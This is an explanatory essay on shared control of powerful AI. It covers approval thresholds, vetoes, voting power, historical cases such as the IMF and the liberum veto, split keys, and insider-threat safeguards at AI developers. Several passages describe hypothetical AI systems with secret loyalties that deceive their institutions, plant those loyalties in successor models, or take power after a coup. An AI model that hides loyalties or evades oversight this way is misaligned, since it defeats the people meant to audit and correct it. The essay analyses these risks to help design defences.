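# Shared control of powerful AI: approvals, vetoes, international consortia and computing power

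## What does shared control of an AI system mean, and what threatens it?

Shared control of an AI system means that certain decisions about it need the consent of more than one independent party. A party can be a person, a company, a state, or a body such as a board or a regulator. The decisions can be large and rare, such as whether to train a new model, or small and frequent, such as whether the system should carry out a particular order. Companies do something similar when they require two signatures on a large payment.

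The case for sharing control holds even if AI systems work as intended. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, leaves open whose goals those are. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) conclude in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize a state whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, a developer can align a system to one person or a few people instead of to society at large. If it fails unnoticed, a would-be ruler may stage a coup with systems that later take power for themselves.

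### Why obedience concentrates power

Rulers and executives have always depended on other people's cooperation. Soldiers often refuse orders to join a coup, and employees sometimes expose their own companies. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Any of those people could resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist. An AI workforce that always obeys would do none of these things, so this check weakens as AI systems become more reliable.

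An AI workforce could be large, though its size is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030, and from estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives between one million and ten billion AI workers. This result depends mostly on the assumption that AI matches the brain in efficiency. Even the low end is not far from Amazon's headcount, and each copy would work nearly five times the hours of an average American employee.

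Power might stay spread out anyway. 80,000 Hours notes that companies may find cheaper ways to reach the frontier, and that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may peter out, which would let laggards catch up. Davidson and colleagues concede that the number of groups training the most expensive models rose from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, although they judge the pressures towards fewer projects to be stronger. Competition between companies would reduce part of the risk, but it would do much less to stop an officeholder who already commands an army or a ministry from replacing its staff with AI.

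### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. The first is an AI workforce with open, undivided loyalty to an institution's leader. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. Leaders have legitimate authority, so "obey the commander" is the right rule most of the time, and it is hard to write the exceptions without making the system less useful.

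The second is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the development work, few humans remain to notice tampering, and one secretly loyal generation can build the same loyalty into the next. Governments and armed forces might then use those later generations. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed. They also cite an auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which every team with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while the team that could only question the model missed it. Under shared control, a party whose auditors can only question the finished model may therefore unknowingly approve a system with a hidden loyalty.

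The third threat is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, which does not require anyone to deploy AI in the army or the civil service. Access can narrow between projects, as costs rise or a government merges its country's AI companies into one. It can also narrow within a project, when executives restrict the best systems on security grounds but keep their own access. Even a short lead could then matter a great deal. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. This is one author's forecast, and much of the worry about a single leader pulling far ahead rests on forecasts like it.

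These three threats can reinforce one another. A chief executive with openly loyal AI systems could order them to build secret loyalties into their successors. Secretly loyal systems could in turn give worse help to everyone except their master, which amounts to exclusive access.

### Where parties can share control

Several groups handle an AI system between its design and its daily use, and parties can divide control at each stage. The table draws mainly on the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

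| Point of control | What the holder decides | One way to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the model learns to follow (the "model spec") | Whom the system obeys and what it refuses | A contract between developer and government fixes rules that neither can change alone |
| Training run | Which data and code shape the model | Separate teams write the rules, turn them into training data and run the training; several people review all code |
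| Model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Who can copy, alter or run the model | Strict access limits; several places store a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change |
| Compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips) | What runs, for whom and how much | Outside parties see who uses the chips and for what, or must consent to large uses |
| Deployment | Where the system goes to work | Company and government can each stop a dangerous deployment |
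| Day-to-day instructions | What the system does now | Orders to military systems need approval from several senior officials |

Some of these measures only let other parties observe. A fingerprint or a usage report helps them object, but it gives them no say unless a rule requires their consent.

The points also depend on one another. Whoever holds the weights and enough compute can run a model without deploying it, and companies routinely do. Anthropic, for example, finished developing Claude Sonnet 3.5 by March 2024 and released it in June. A rule that covers only releases would not apply during those months. Likewise, if someone plants a secret loyalty during training, every later approval applies to the compromised model.

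"Collective control" can also mean that the public takes part, such as by voting. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They look for places where public preferences could enter, from the decision to build a system at all to its behaviour in use, and they propose tests such as whether stating a preference can ever leave a person worse off. Their formal model of a finished system excludes the developer from the stakeholders, because the developer ultimately decides what the system looks like. Dividing authority among a few parties addresses that power to decide. The two approaches can be combined, but a company that consults the public and is free to ignore the result still has sole control.

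### The powers inside "control"

To say that a party "has control" leaves open what it can do. At least six powers matter here:

- proposing a decision, for instance asking to release a model;
- approving it, which may be one of several approvals that the rules require;
- vetoing it, which means stopping it by refusing consent, without the power to make the decision alone;
- carrying it out, for example by switching on public access;
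- overriding the normal procedure through an emergency, maintenance or recovery route;
- changing the rules on who must approve, how many approvals a decision needs, or which decisions need approval at all.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists nine types of authority, including control over the official record of what happened, and treats override as a further power that can change who is able to act. Its authors work for a Chinese security company, and the paper has no field data and has not been peer reviewed. It is useful for its method, which takes one concrete action, lists every route by which it could happen, notes who controls each step, and finds the smallest groups that could complete a route without anyone else.

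One example is a device that signs digital documents. Party C prepares the signing command, and party B, which guards the device, either refuses it or produces the signature. Signing this way requires both C and B. A third party, the administrator A, can install maintenance software and sign through that without B's approval. The smallest groups that can produce a signature are therefore {C, B} and {A}, so B can veto C but not A.

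A veto can stop an action only if it blocks every route to that action. Even then, the restrained party might rewrite the rule that the veto-holder applies, supply by itself everything that the veto-holder checks, or switch the check off. Wu and colleagues test for each of these failures separately. They note that all of these judgments depend on which routes are listed, so a forgotten maintenance interface or a shared administrator can change the answer.

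### Three signatures and one appointment

Suppose a company requires its head of safety, head of security and general counsel to sign off before it releases a model. Under the rules, any one of the three can stop a release, and the chief executive has no vote. But the chief executive appoints all three and can dismiss them, and so could replace anyone who refuses to sign.

Suppose a model's release requires three signatures, and the head of safety refuses to sign. The chief executive replaces her with a deputy, who signs. The release now has three valid signatures, and nobody has broken a rule. The signatories have formal control, meaning what the rules grant. The chief executive has actual control, meaning what a party can do in practice, because the chief executive alone can get the model released. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, a payment system that needs two approvals out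 of three. If a single service can restore the login credentials of all three approvers, whoever runs that service can supply both approvals.

Requiring officials' signatures still limits a leader somewhat, even one who can dismiss those officials, because a dismissal can damage the leader politically. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line complied. Davidson and colleagues cite the episode as a case of officials checking power by refusing, but it also shows a leader working down the line until someone agrees. The episode damaged Nixon because people refused in public, and a chief executive who could fill the three posts with loyal AI systems would avoid that damage.

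The company could have an outside body appoint the signatories for fixed terms and bar the chief executive from removing them. This would be a real improvement, but it could still leave ways around the rule. The chief executive might use the model inside the company without releasing it, hand the weights to a partner, or call the release a "test" that the rule does not cover. The board might also amend the rule.

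Formal and actual control can also differ in the other direction, when a party with a minority of votes gets its way. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI holds three of nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. Apex also provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the proposal fails. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows a weakness that counting seats would miss, which is that the other six members vote freely but rely on information selected by Apex's systems.

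### Three kinds of proposal, two ways to fail

Proposals for sharing control over powerful AI fall into three families. Approvals and vetoes leave one developer in charge of a system but let others, such as staff, a board or a government, withhold consent. In a consortium, several states or companies run a project jointly and divide the votes, the weights and the benefits. Compute proposals would restrict the chips so that certain uses go ahead only if several parties agree, wherever the model came from. A scheme can combine these approaches, for instance a consortium that stores its weights under several keys.

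Any of these can fail by capture, in which one party comes to decide alone, whether or not the written rules have changed. The company with three signatures was captured from the day it adopted its rule. They can also fail by deadlock, in which the parties cannot agree and so cannot make any new decision. Requiring more approvals generally makes capture harder and deadlock more likely, and the size of both effects depends on how many refusals it takes to stop a decision.

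The effect of deadlock depends on the default, which is what happens when the parties disagree. If two states must both consent before a system starts, disagreement leaves it off, but if both must consent before it shuts down, disagreement leaves it running, and the state that wants it running can get its way by refusing to talk. The party that prefers the default then decides alone for as long as the deadlock lasts, which is hard to distinguish from capture.

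Attempts to prevent deadlock can also lead to capture. Parties that fear a stalemate have reason to create an emergency override, and whoever holds it can bypass everyone else's veto. Whoever has the power to change the rules can do the same, though they do not always do so. Davidson and colleagues, writing in 2025, point to the filibuster in the United States Senate, which lets a minority block most legislation. A simple majority could abolish it, but none had done so by then.

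## How many approvals should a decision need?

The simplest way to share control is a k-of-n rule, under which a decision needs approval from at least k of n parties. Someone who wants to decide alone must control k parties. A blocking group needs n − k + 1 parties, because their refusal leaves fewer than k to approve the decision. With nine parties and six required approvals, it takes six parties to capture control and four to block a decision. Requiring seven approvals raises the first number to seven and lowers the second to three.

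### The arithmetic for nine parties

Suppose that a decision needs approval from six of nine parties, and that someone seeking control has a 10% chance of corrupting each party, independently of the others. The 10% is an invented figure for illustration. There are 84 ways to choose six parties out of nine. The chance that a particular six are corrupt and the other three honest is 0.1^6 × 0.9^3, or about 0.00000073. Multiplying by 84, and adding the much rarer cases of seven, eight and nine corrupt parties, gives a 0.0064% chance of capture, roughly one in 16,000.

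Deadlock works the same way. If each party independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that at least four are unavailable at once is 0.83%.

| Approvals required, out of nine | Blocking group | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.000008% | 23% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

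The harms in the two columns aren't equal. A deadlock may end when the missing party returns, but someone who captures the group may also gain the power to change its rules and never give it up. A designer could reasonably accept a fair number of deadlocks to avoid one capture, if the default is tolerable during a deadlock.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

One actor might control all nine parties, for example because the same company employs them all or one service can reset all their passwords. If there is a 2% chance of this, the chance of capture becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000064, or about 2%, which is some 300 times higher than before. Raising the threshold barely helps, as going from five required approvals to nine only lowers the chance from 2.1% to 2.0%. Adding a tenth party does not help either if the same actor controls it too.

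An approval requirement is also much weaker when only some members depend on each other. In the 80,000 Hours scenario of a captured council, one company held three of nine seats. Suppose decisions needed six votes and each of the other six members had an independent 10% chance of siding with the company. The company would then need only three of them to pass a decision, and its chance of success would be 1.6%, compared with 0.0064% if all nine members were independent and each had a 10% chance of siding with it. To block a decision, it would need only one of the six, and it would have a 47% chance of getting at least one.

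The one-in-16,000 independent risk would be the main risk only if the chance of common control were even lower, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that about nine real officials or companies. Halving the shared risk from 2% to 1% would help more than eliminating the independent risk. So it is usually better to separate the parties' employers, funding, login systems and sources of advice than to add more parties.

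### Unequal votes

Many organisations give larger members more votes, but a party's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and a decision needs 51. The combinations that can pass a decision are A with B, A with C, and all three. A party is decisive in a combination if the decision would fail without it. A is decisive in all three combinations, B only in the first and C only in the second. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, divides each party's count by the total for all parties, which here is five. This gives A 60% of the power and B and C 20% each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C.

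If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C together fall one vote short. A and B then have 50% of the power each, and C has none. Luxembourg was in the same position as C from 1958 to 1972 (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). It had one vote in the Council of what is now the European Union but could never affect the outcome. Every other member had an even number of votes and the threshold was twelve, so Luxembourg's vote could never bring a losing total up to twelve.

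The approval threshold therefore deserves as much bargaining as the vote shares, both in an AI consortium and in the rules for approving updates to AI chips.

### The United States in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives each of its 191 members the same number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota. A member's quota is its financial stake in the Fund. The Board of Governors usually decides by a simple majority, but some major decisions need 85% of all votes. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block any of these major decisions by itself.

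Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf index at thresholds from 50% to 87%. The United States has 23.26% of the power at a 50% threshold but only 2.90% at 85%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, which each hold between 5.31% and 6.14% of the votes. This happens because a combination of members that reaches 85% usually does so narrowly, so losing any large member drops it below the threshold.

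At 85%, the United States can block a major decision alone. Japan, China and Germany can block one if all three refuse, but no two of them can, so the four countries are not equally powerful. The Banzhaf index counts how often a member is decisive, treating every combination of members as equally likely. It doesn't show who can block a decision alone, which matters more for a veto.

The American veto is now holding up a decision. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in all quotas, which takes effect only once members with 85% of the quotas consent in writing. According to *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2025), 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States had not, and because it holds more than 15% of the quotas, the others cannot reach 85% without it.

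A simple majority of the Fund's Executive Board can extend the deadline, so the proposal can remain open without passing. In May 2026 the Board extended it again, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

The US administration cannot consent by itself, because US law requires Congress to authorise any change to the US quota. This requirement had already delayed the previous quota increase, which the governors agreed in December 2010. More than three years later, the Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises Congress, reported that most members had approved the increase but the United States had not. According to the IMF, members could begin paying for it only after January 2016. A state's veto can therefore belong in practice to its legislature, which answers to different people from the administration and works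 to a different timetable.

The Fund has kept working through the delay. Its staff judged in late 2025 that it had adequate resources, because most of its creditors had extended temporary loans. The lasting harm may be to its membership. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) puts China's share of world output at 17.7% in 2024, against about 6% of the IMF's votes. Many observers think frustration over voting shares helped prompt China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The United States has let its IMF share decline over the decades but has taken care to keep its veto.

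It is less clear whether the veto gives the United States wider control of the IMF. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* describes how the former chief of staff to the US Treasury secretary took the Fund's second-highest post, and the Fund reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised President Trump's tariffs. The economist who got the job had also criticised the tariffs. The United States is also the Fund's largest contributor and could threaten to leave, so its influence over appointments may have little to do with the 85% rule.

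### Veto players and the default

In the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory, a veto player is any person or body whose agreement a change requires. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone would accept, or leave it the same, but can never enlarge it. The status quo therefore never becomes easier to change. How much harder it becomes, if at all, depends on what the new veto player wants and on what happens if nobody agrees.

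Suppose three parties must all agree on how many months of outside testing an AI model needs before release. The current rule is 5 months, the parties prefer 6, 8 and 9, and each accepts any figure closer to its preference than the current rule. The party that prefers 6 will accept anything between 5 and 7. The other two would accept those figures and higher ones, so any agreement must fall between 5 and 7. Adding a fourth party that prefers 7 months would not change this range, because it would accept any of those figures. If the fourth party preferred 4 months, it would block every change, since it would accept only figures between 3 and 5.

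If there is currently no testing rule, the party that prefers 4 months will accept anything under 8, because that is closer to 4 than zero is. The other three will accept those figures as well. The parties were deadlocked when the default was 5 months, but they can now agree on a wide range of rules, even though their preferences and the number of approvals required are the same. Whoever makes the proposal also gains a good deal. For example, the party that prefers 9 months could propose a little under 8 and expect everyone to accept it.

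Real negotiators trade favours between issues and sometimes refuse on principle, which this model leaves out. It still gives a designer a reason to check which party is happiest with the default before choosing a threshold, because a strict rule may let that party keep the default with few allies or none.

### A parliament where one vote was enough

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the *liberum veto* let a single deputy end a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had passed. A deputy first used the veto to end a session in 1652. During the reign of Augustus III, from the 1730s to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

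In k-of-n terms, the Sejm's blocking group had one member, and the chamber had far more than nine. In a hypothetical chamber of 150 deputies, each with an independent 1% chance of taking a bribe, the chance that at least one takes it is 78%. Foreign powers, including Russia and Prussia, did buy deputies. They didn't need a majority or a policy of their own, because old laws stayed in force when a decision was blocked. Those laws left the Commonwealth with low taxes and a small army, which suited its neighbours. The refusals looked like deadlock inside the Sejm, but they gave those neighbours much of what capturing it would have given them.

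The Commonwealth also had a way around the veto. Nobles could form a league called a confederation, and a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. Russia used this too. In 1767–68, with Russian troops in Warsaw, a confederated Sejm followed Russia's wishes and wrote the *liberum veto* into a set of laws meant to be permanent. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. The veto was only one cause, along with overly powerful nobles and much stronger neighbours.

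### Do vetoes work only when they are binding?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want AI researchers and affected communities to have an institutional veto, a formal authority to halt the transfer or use of research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon. They compare three existing regimes and conclude that a veto must be binding, must apply at a specific decision instead of to knowledge in general, and must carry automatic consequences for breaches.

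Research ethics boards are a good example of a required approval. The United States created its current system after the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades. Researchers covered by the federal rules cannot start a study on people until a board approves it, and an institution without a working board can lose its federal funding. But the boards do not control how others later use published results. Sahoo and colleagues also concede that institutions can capture the boards that oversee them.

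Export controls also require two parties to agree. A company needs a government licence before it sends a listed technology abroad, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. But no one else can stop a shipment that the company and the government both want, so export controls are a weak model for restraining a government.

The nuclear case does not support the claim in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can refuse to certify that a state is keeping its commitments, but it cannot stop a reactor or impose sanctions. It refers violations to the UN Security Council. Sahoo and colleagues call the consequences automatic, but note that the Council's permanent members can use their vetoes to shield themselves and their allies. They count nine nuclear-armed states today, against forecasts of twenty to thirty by the 1980s. If the regime deserves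 some of the credit, inspection without a binding veto did some good. But the forecasts may have been wrong, and American promises to defend allies probably also persuaded some states not to build a bomb.

"Only when binding" therefore looks too strong. A veto can also fail when it is binding and tied to a decision, as the *liberum veto* was. Sahoo and colleagues chose three regimes that they regard as at least partly successful, so their comparison cannot show how often binding vetoes fail. Their simple mathematical model assumes that vetoes work. Its formula makes about 13% of responsibility enforceable in a chain of six actors, but the model sets that figure to 100% once a veto exists.

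The three regimes probably differ partly because of what happens when the overseer does nothing. If an ethics board or a licensing office does not act, the study or shipment does not go ahead, whereas a reactor keeps running if nuclear inspectors do not act. A binding veto seems most dependable when silence counts as a refusal and the restrained party needs an answer before it can proceed.

One of the sample charters that Sahoo and colleagues offer requires votes to block a use of research, when it should require votes to approve one. It sets up a university committee of eight, and a use goes ahead unless five members vote to veto it. A company that wants the technology therefore needs four members to stay away or abstain. If the charter required five votes to approve the use, the company would have to persuade five members, and every absence would count against it.

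## Do multi-person approvals and split keys stop a single insider?

A company can apply a k-of-n rule to its own staff. In the simplest version, nobody can access the model weights unless a colleague agrees. Some leading AI developers already do this, and it makes it much harder for one employee to steal a model. The rule does far less to restrain the people who run the company, because they choose the employees and decide what the business needs.

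### Two people to reach the weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early version of the idea in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*. Under this design, no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that major technology companies already used this design to guard against insiders, and that small AI developers could afford it too. The US National Security Agency had announced a similar rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied many of its secret files.

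Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard that the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under this standard, an employee who needs the model weights proves their identity with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must then authorise the request at the time it is made, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights with that account alone.

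An approval rule doesn't protect the weights if one engineer can rewrite the software that enforces it and grant themselves access. Anthropic therefore requires additional reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but Claude is a weak second reviewer against the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about, because someone who had planted a loyalty in Claude would also control the reviewer.

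OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage holding its model weights needs approval from more than one person. Google has long required a second engineer to review code before it can run with access to users' data. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily judge how often staff get around the rules. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps in 2025, so some bypasses evidently existed.

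Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, does not mention two-party approval by name. It promises protections at least as rigorous as those in place in February 2026 but does not specify the tools. The newer emphasis is on monitoring. By January 2027 the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This monitoring would catch some things that two-party approval would miss, such as an engineer who gets access for a good reason and then misuses it. But it gives nobody a veto, and how well it protects against misuse by the company's leaders depends on who reads the results.

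### Which insiders the rule covers

Anthropic divides insiders into two groups. "Basic" insiders have no access, standing or temporary, to the systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" insiders have standing access or can request temporary access. The 2025 security standard covers basic insiders, but not sophisticated ones or insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced.

Under these definitions, anyone who can submit a request to the two-party system counts as a sophisticated insider, however ordinary their skills, and so falls outside the standard. The rule still hinders such a person by requiring a colleague's approval, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop them.

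Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes. The company widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated the standard. In announcing the standard, Anthropic said that the controls mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers and that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

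A decision by leadership is a different problem from theft. If the chief executive orders staff to give a partner the weights, or to train a version without safeguards for a private project, the employee who requests access has a valid business reason and the second approver has little ground to refuse. The approval system would record the access and allow it.

According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends that the AI industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps such industry-wide recommendations in a separate section from the company's own roadmap and risk reports.

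Protecting the weights also does not prevent unauthorized use of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use its models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block biological-weapons content. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic closed the gap within hours of learning of it, but it had been open for several weeks.

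This matters more for an insider seeking power than for a thief, because the insider needs what the model can do and has little use for a copy. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that AI companies appeared to have no rules for using their advanced models internally. They propose that each company give staff tiered access according to need, with a dedicated team to enforce it. They note that industries handling dangerous pathogens and new pesticides already limit who may use their products internally.

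### Measures against senior insiders

Senior executives may already hold the permissions they need, or can demand them. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose several measures that should work even against the most senior staff.

Companies train models without safeguards for research and testing, and these models will help with almost any request. A company could require several people to give permission before anyone uses such a model, or allow access only through an interface that logs every use. Better still, it could avoid keeping such models by training one for a particular test and deleting it afterwards. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this could even prevent a leader from forming the ambition to seize power, because a leader might start to consider a coup only after asking such a model for strategic advice and hearing that it was the best way to reach their goals.

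Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, is difficult to put under multi-person approval. Any fine-tuning run can remove safeguards, and technical staff fine-tune models constantly as part of their normal research. Requiring several signatures for every run would slow the whole company, while exempting small runs would leave an obvious way around the rule. Davidson and colleagues say this problem needs more research.

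Separation of duties guards against secret loyalties by giving each stage of training to a different team. Someone on only one team would find it much harder to plant a loyalty than someone who could influence every stage. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of the stages even after AI can do all the work. Otherwise an executive could give every stage to copies of one obedient system, and the stages would no longer be under independent control.

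They also want several people to review all code used in developing a model, because a well-hidden loyalty may need very specific code that a reviewer could spot. A person who can read the code but has no reason to suspect anything may still miss it.

A model's digital fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from its weights file by a standard mathematical function called a hash. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so anyone who keeps a copy of the original string can check later whether the weights have changed. This check would not detect a loyalty planted during training, because the original fingerprint would be computed from weights that already contained it.

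The check also has to cover the model that is running, since a company could show auditors one file and serve users from another. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and that it works on the systems that serve real users. The company now also signs all its internal traffic of model output, which has so far revealed one harmless error. A fingerprint would be much more useful to outside parties if they could run such a check themselves.

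Checking the training itself has proved less useful. For a time, Anthropic had a separate process examine a sample of its training data and rewards to see whether they matched the document that sets out Claude's intended values. The process found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, and the company stopped running it routinely. That is a reasonable way to save staff time if the aim is to find mistakes. But the lack of findings is weak evidence about the check's value against deliberate tampering, because sabotage is rare and even a useful check would find nothing in most years.

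All of these measures take time, and the logs can create legal risk if a court demands them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures on the way to seizing power. They reply that measures are harder to remove when they are well justified and impose little burden, and that no single leader can remove certain others, such as government oversight. They also think that some leaders would never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity, which seems plausible for some people but is hard to test.

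### Two people can conspire

A two-person rule relies on the second person being honest. Davidson and colleagues concede in a footnote about code review that two people could conspire to write and approve code that plants a secret loyalty.

A thief's chance of getting a willing second approver depends heavily on who chooses that person. Suppose that 50 employees can approve a request and that each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help with a theft (an invented figure). If the system assigns an approver at random, the thief has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If the thief can choose and knows their colleagues well, the chance rises to about 39%, the probability that at least one of the 50 is willing. The real advantage of choosing is smaller, because the thief has to guess who is willing and a wrong guess may lead to a report. Still, random assignment takes almost no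 effort, and a company could also require the approver to work in a different department.

Measures that don't depend on anyone's consent also help. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, though it called these controls preliminary in 2025. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying it out would take more than eleven days, giving the security team that long to notice. The limit slows two conspirators as much as one, unless they can change it.

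### Splitting a secret key

Cryptography offers a stricter form of shared control than office procedures do, because it makes approval mathematically necessary. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the sums use a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so that 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Each participant receives one point on that line:

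- Ana gets x = 1, y = 10.
- Ben gets x = 2, y = 2 (7 + 6 = 13).
- Chloe gets x = 3, y = 5 (7 + 9 = 16).

Two points determine a line. Ana and Ben subtract her value from his and get 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on the eleven-hour clock, so the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back one step from Ana's point to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Ben and Chloe, or Ana and Chloe, get the same answer.

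Ana learns nothing about the secret from her point alone, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through her point, and the dealer was equally likely to have drawn any of these lines. To require three people instead of two, the dealer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems replace the eleven-hour clock with one that has so many hours that nobody can guess the secret by trying every possibility.

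The dealer who splits a key knows the whole key and can keep a copy. Cryptographers have found ways for a group to create a key jointly so that nobody ever holds all of it. Nothing comparable exists in practice for a large AI model, because the company that trains it has the complete weights from the beginning.

### Why splitting the key to a model achieves less

A developer could encrypt a model's weights and split the decryption key among, for example, itself, an auditor and a government agency, so that any two of them could unlock the file. A thief could not use the encrypted file. The developer could not use the model on its own either, provided it had deleted every other copy, which is very hard for the other two to verify.

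Split keys protect a model's weights only until the model runs, because chips need the weights in readable form to do their calculations. Once two holders have unlocked the file, whoever operates the machines can run the model on any task and may be able to copy it. A holder who later changes their mind cannot withdraw consent by withholding their share. States that split a model's weights among themselves would face the same limit.

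Cryptographic techniques let several parties run calculations on data that stays split among them, so that no machine ever holds the model's weights in full. These techniques work for small problems. In 2023, a research system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with seven billion parameters, and the strongest models are much larger. Faster methods have appeared since, but running a leading model this way still looks impractical.

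Control of the hardware therefore matters at least as much as control of the key, and AI developers often don't own their hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promises to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three develop AI and rent out the data centres where Anthropic runs its models. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent protections, including multi-person code review and access approval. But this is a contractual promise about another company's staff, and that company's executives can give their staff orders just as Anthropic's can.

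Some of this could change if chips checked for approvals while a model runs, or if the holders had to renew their consent regularly. With renewal, the model would also stop by default if the holders did nothing.

### Nuclear weapons: who the two-person rule binds

The US military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise if the other is doing something wrong. A second person who doesn't understand the task can't check it, even if their approval is required.

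In the underground posts that control American land-based missiles, two officers must act at the same time, using switches too far apart for one person to reach. A launch normally also needs a second post to agree. If only one post sends the command, the missiles launch after a delay unless another post cancels it. So both officers in a post must actively consent, but the other posts approve by default. The designers presumably chose this default so that a surviving post could still launch after an enemy attack had destroyed most of the others.

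Missile launch officers are not politically independent of each other, because they belong to the same service and train to follow the same orders. They can use codes to confirm that an order is authentic, but they have no way to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

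A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and neither the secretary of defence nor Congress has a veto. Advisers may object, and officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order. In 2017 the general in charge of the nuclear forces said publicly that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. It is unknown whether any of this would stop a determined president. The president has sole authority because of fears that a shared decision could deadlock, and land-based missiles from Russia could arrive in about half an hour.

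The two-person rule even strengthens the president's sole control, because it stops everyone else from launching without permission. Similarly, if employees of an AI company need a colleague's approval to access a powerful model, but executives are exempt or can order the approval, the rule could leave the executives as the only people who can use the model freely.

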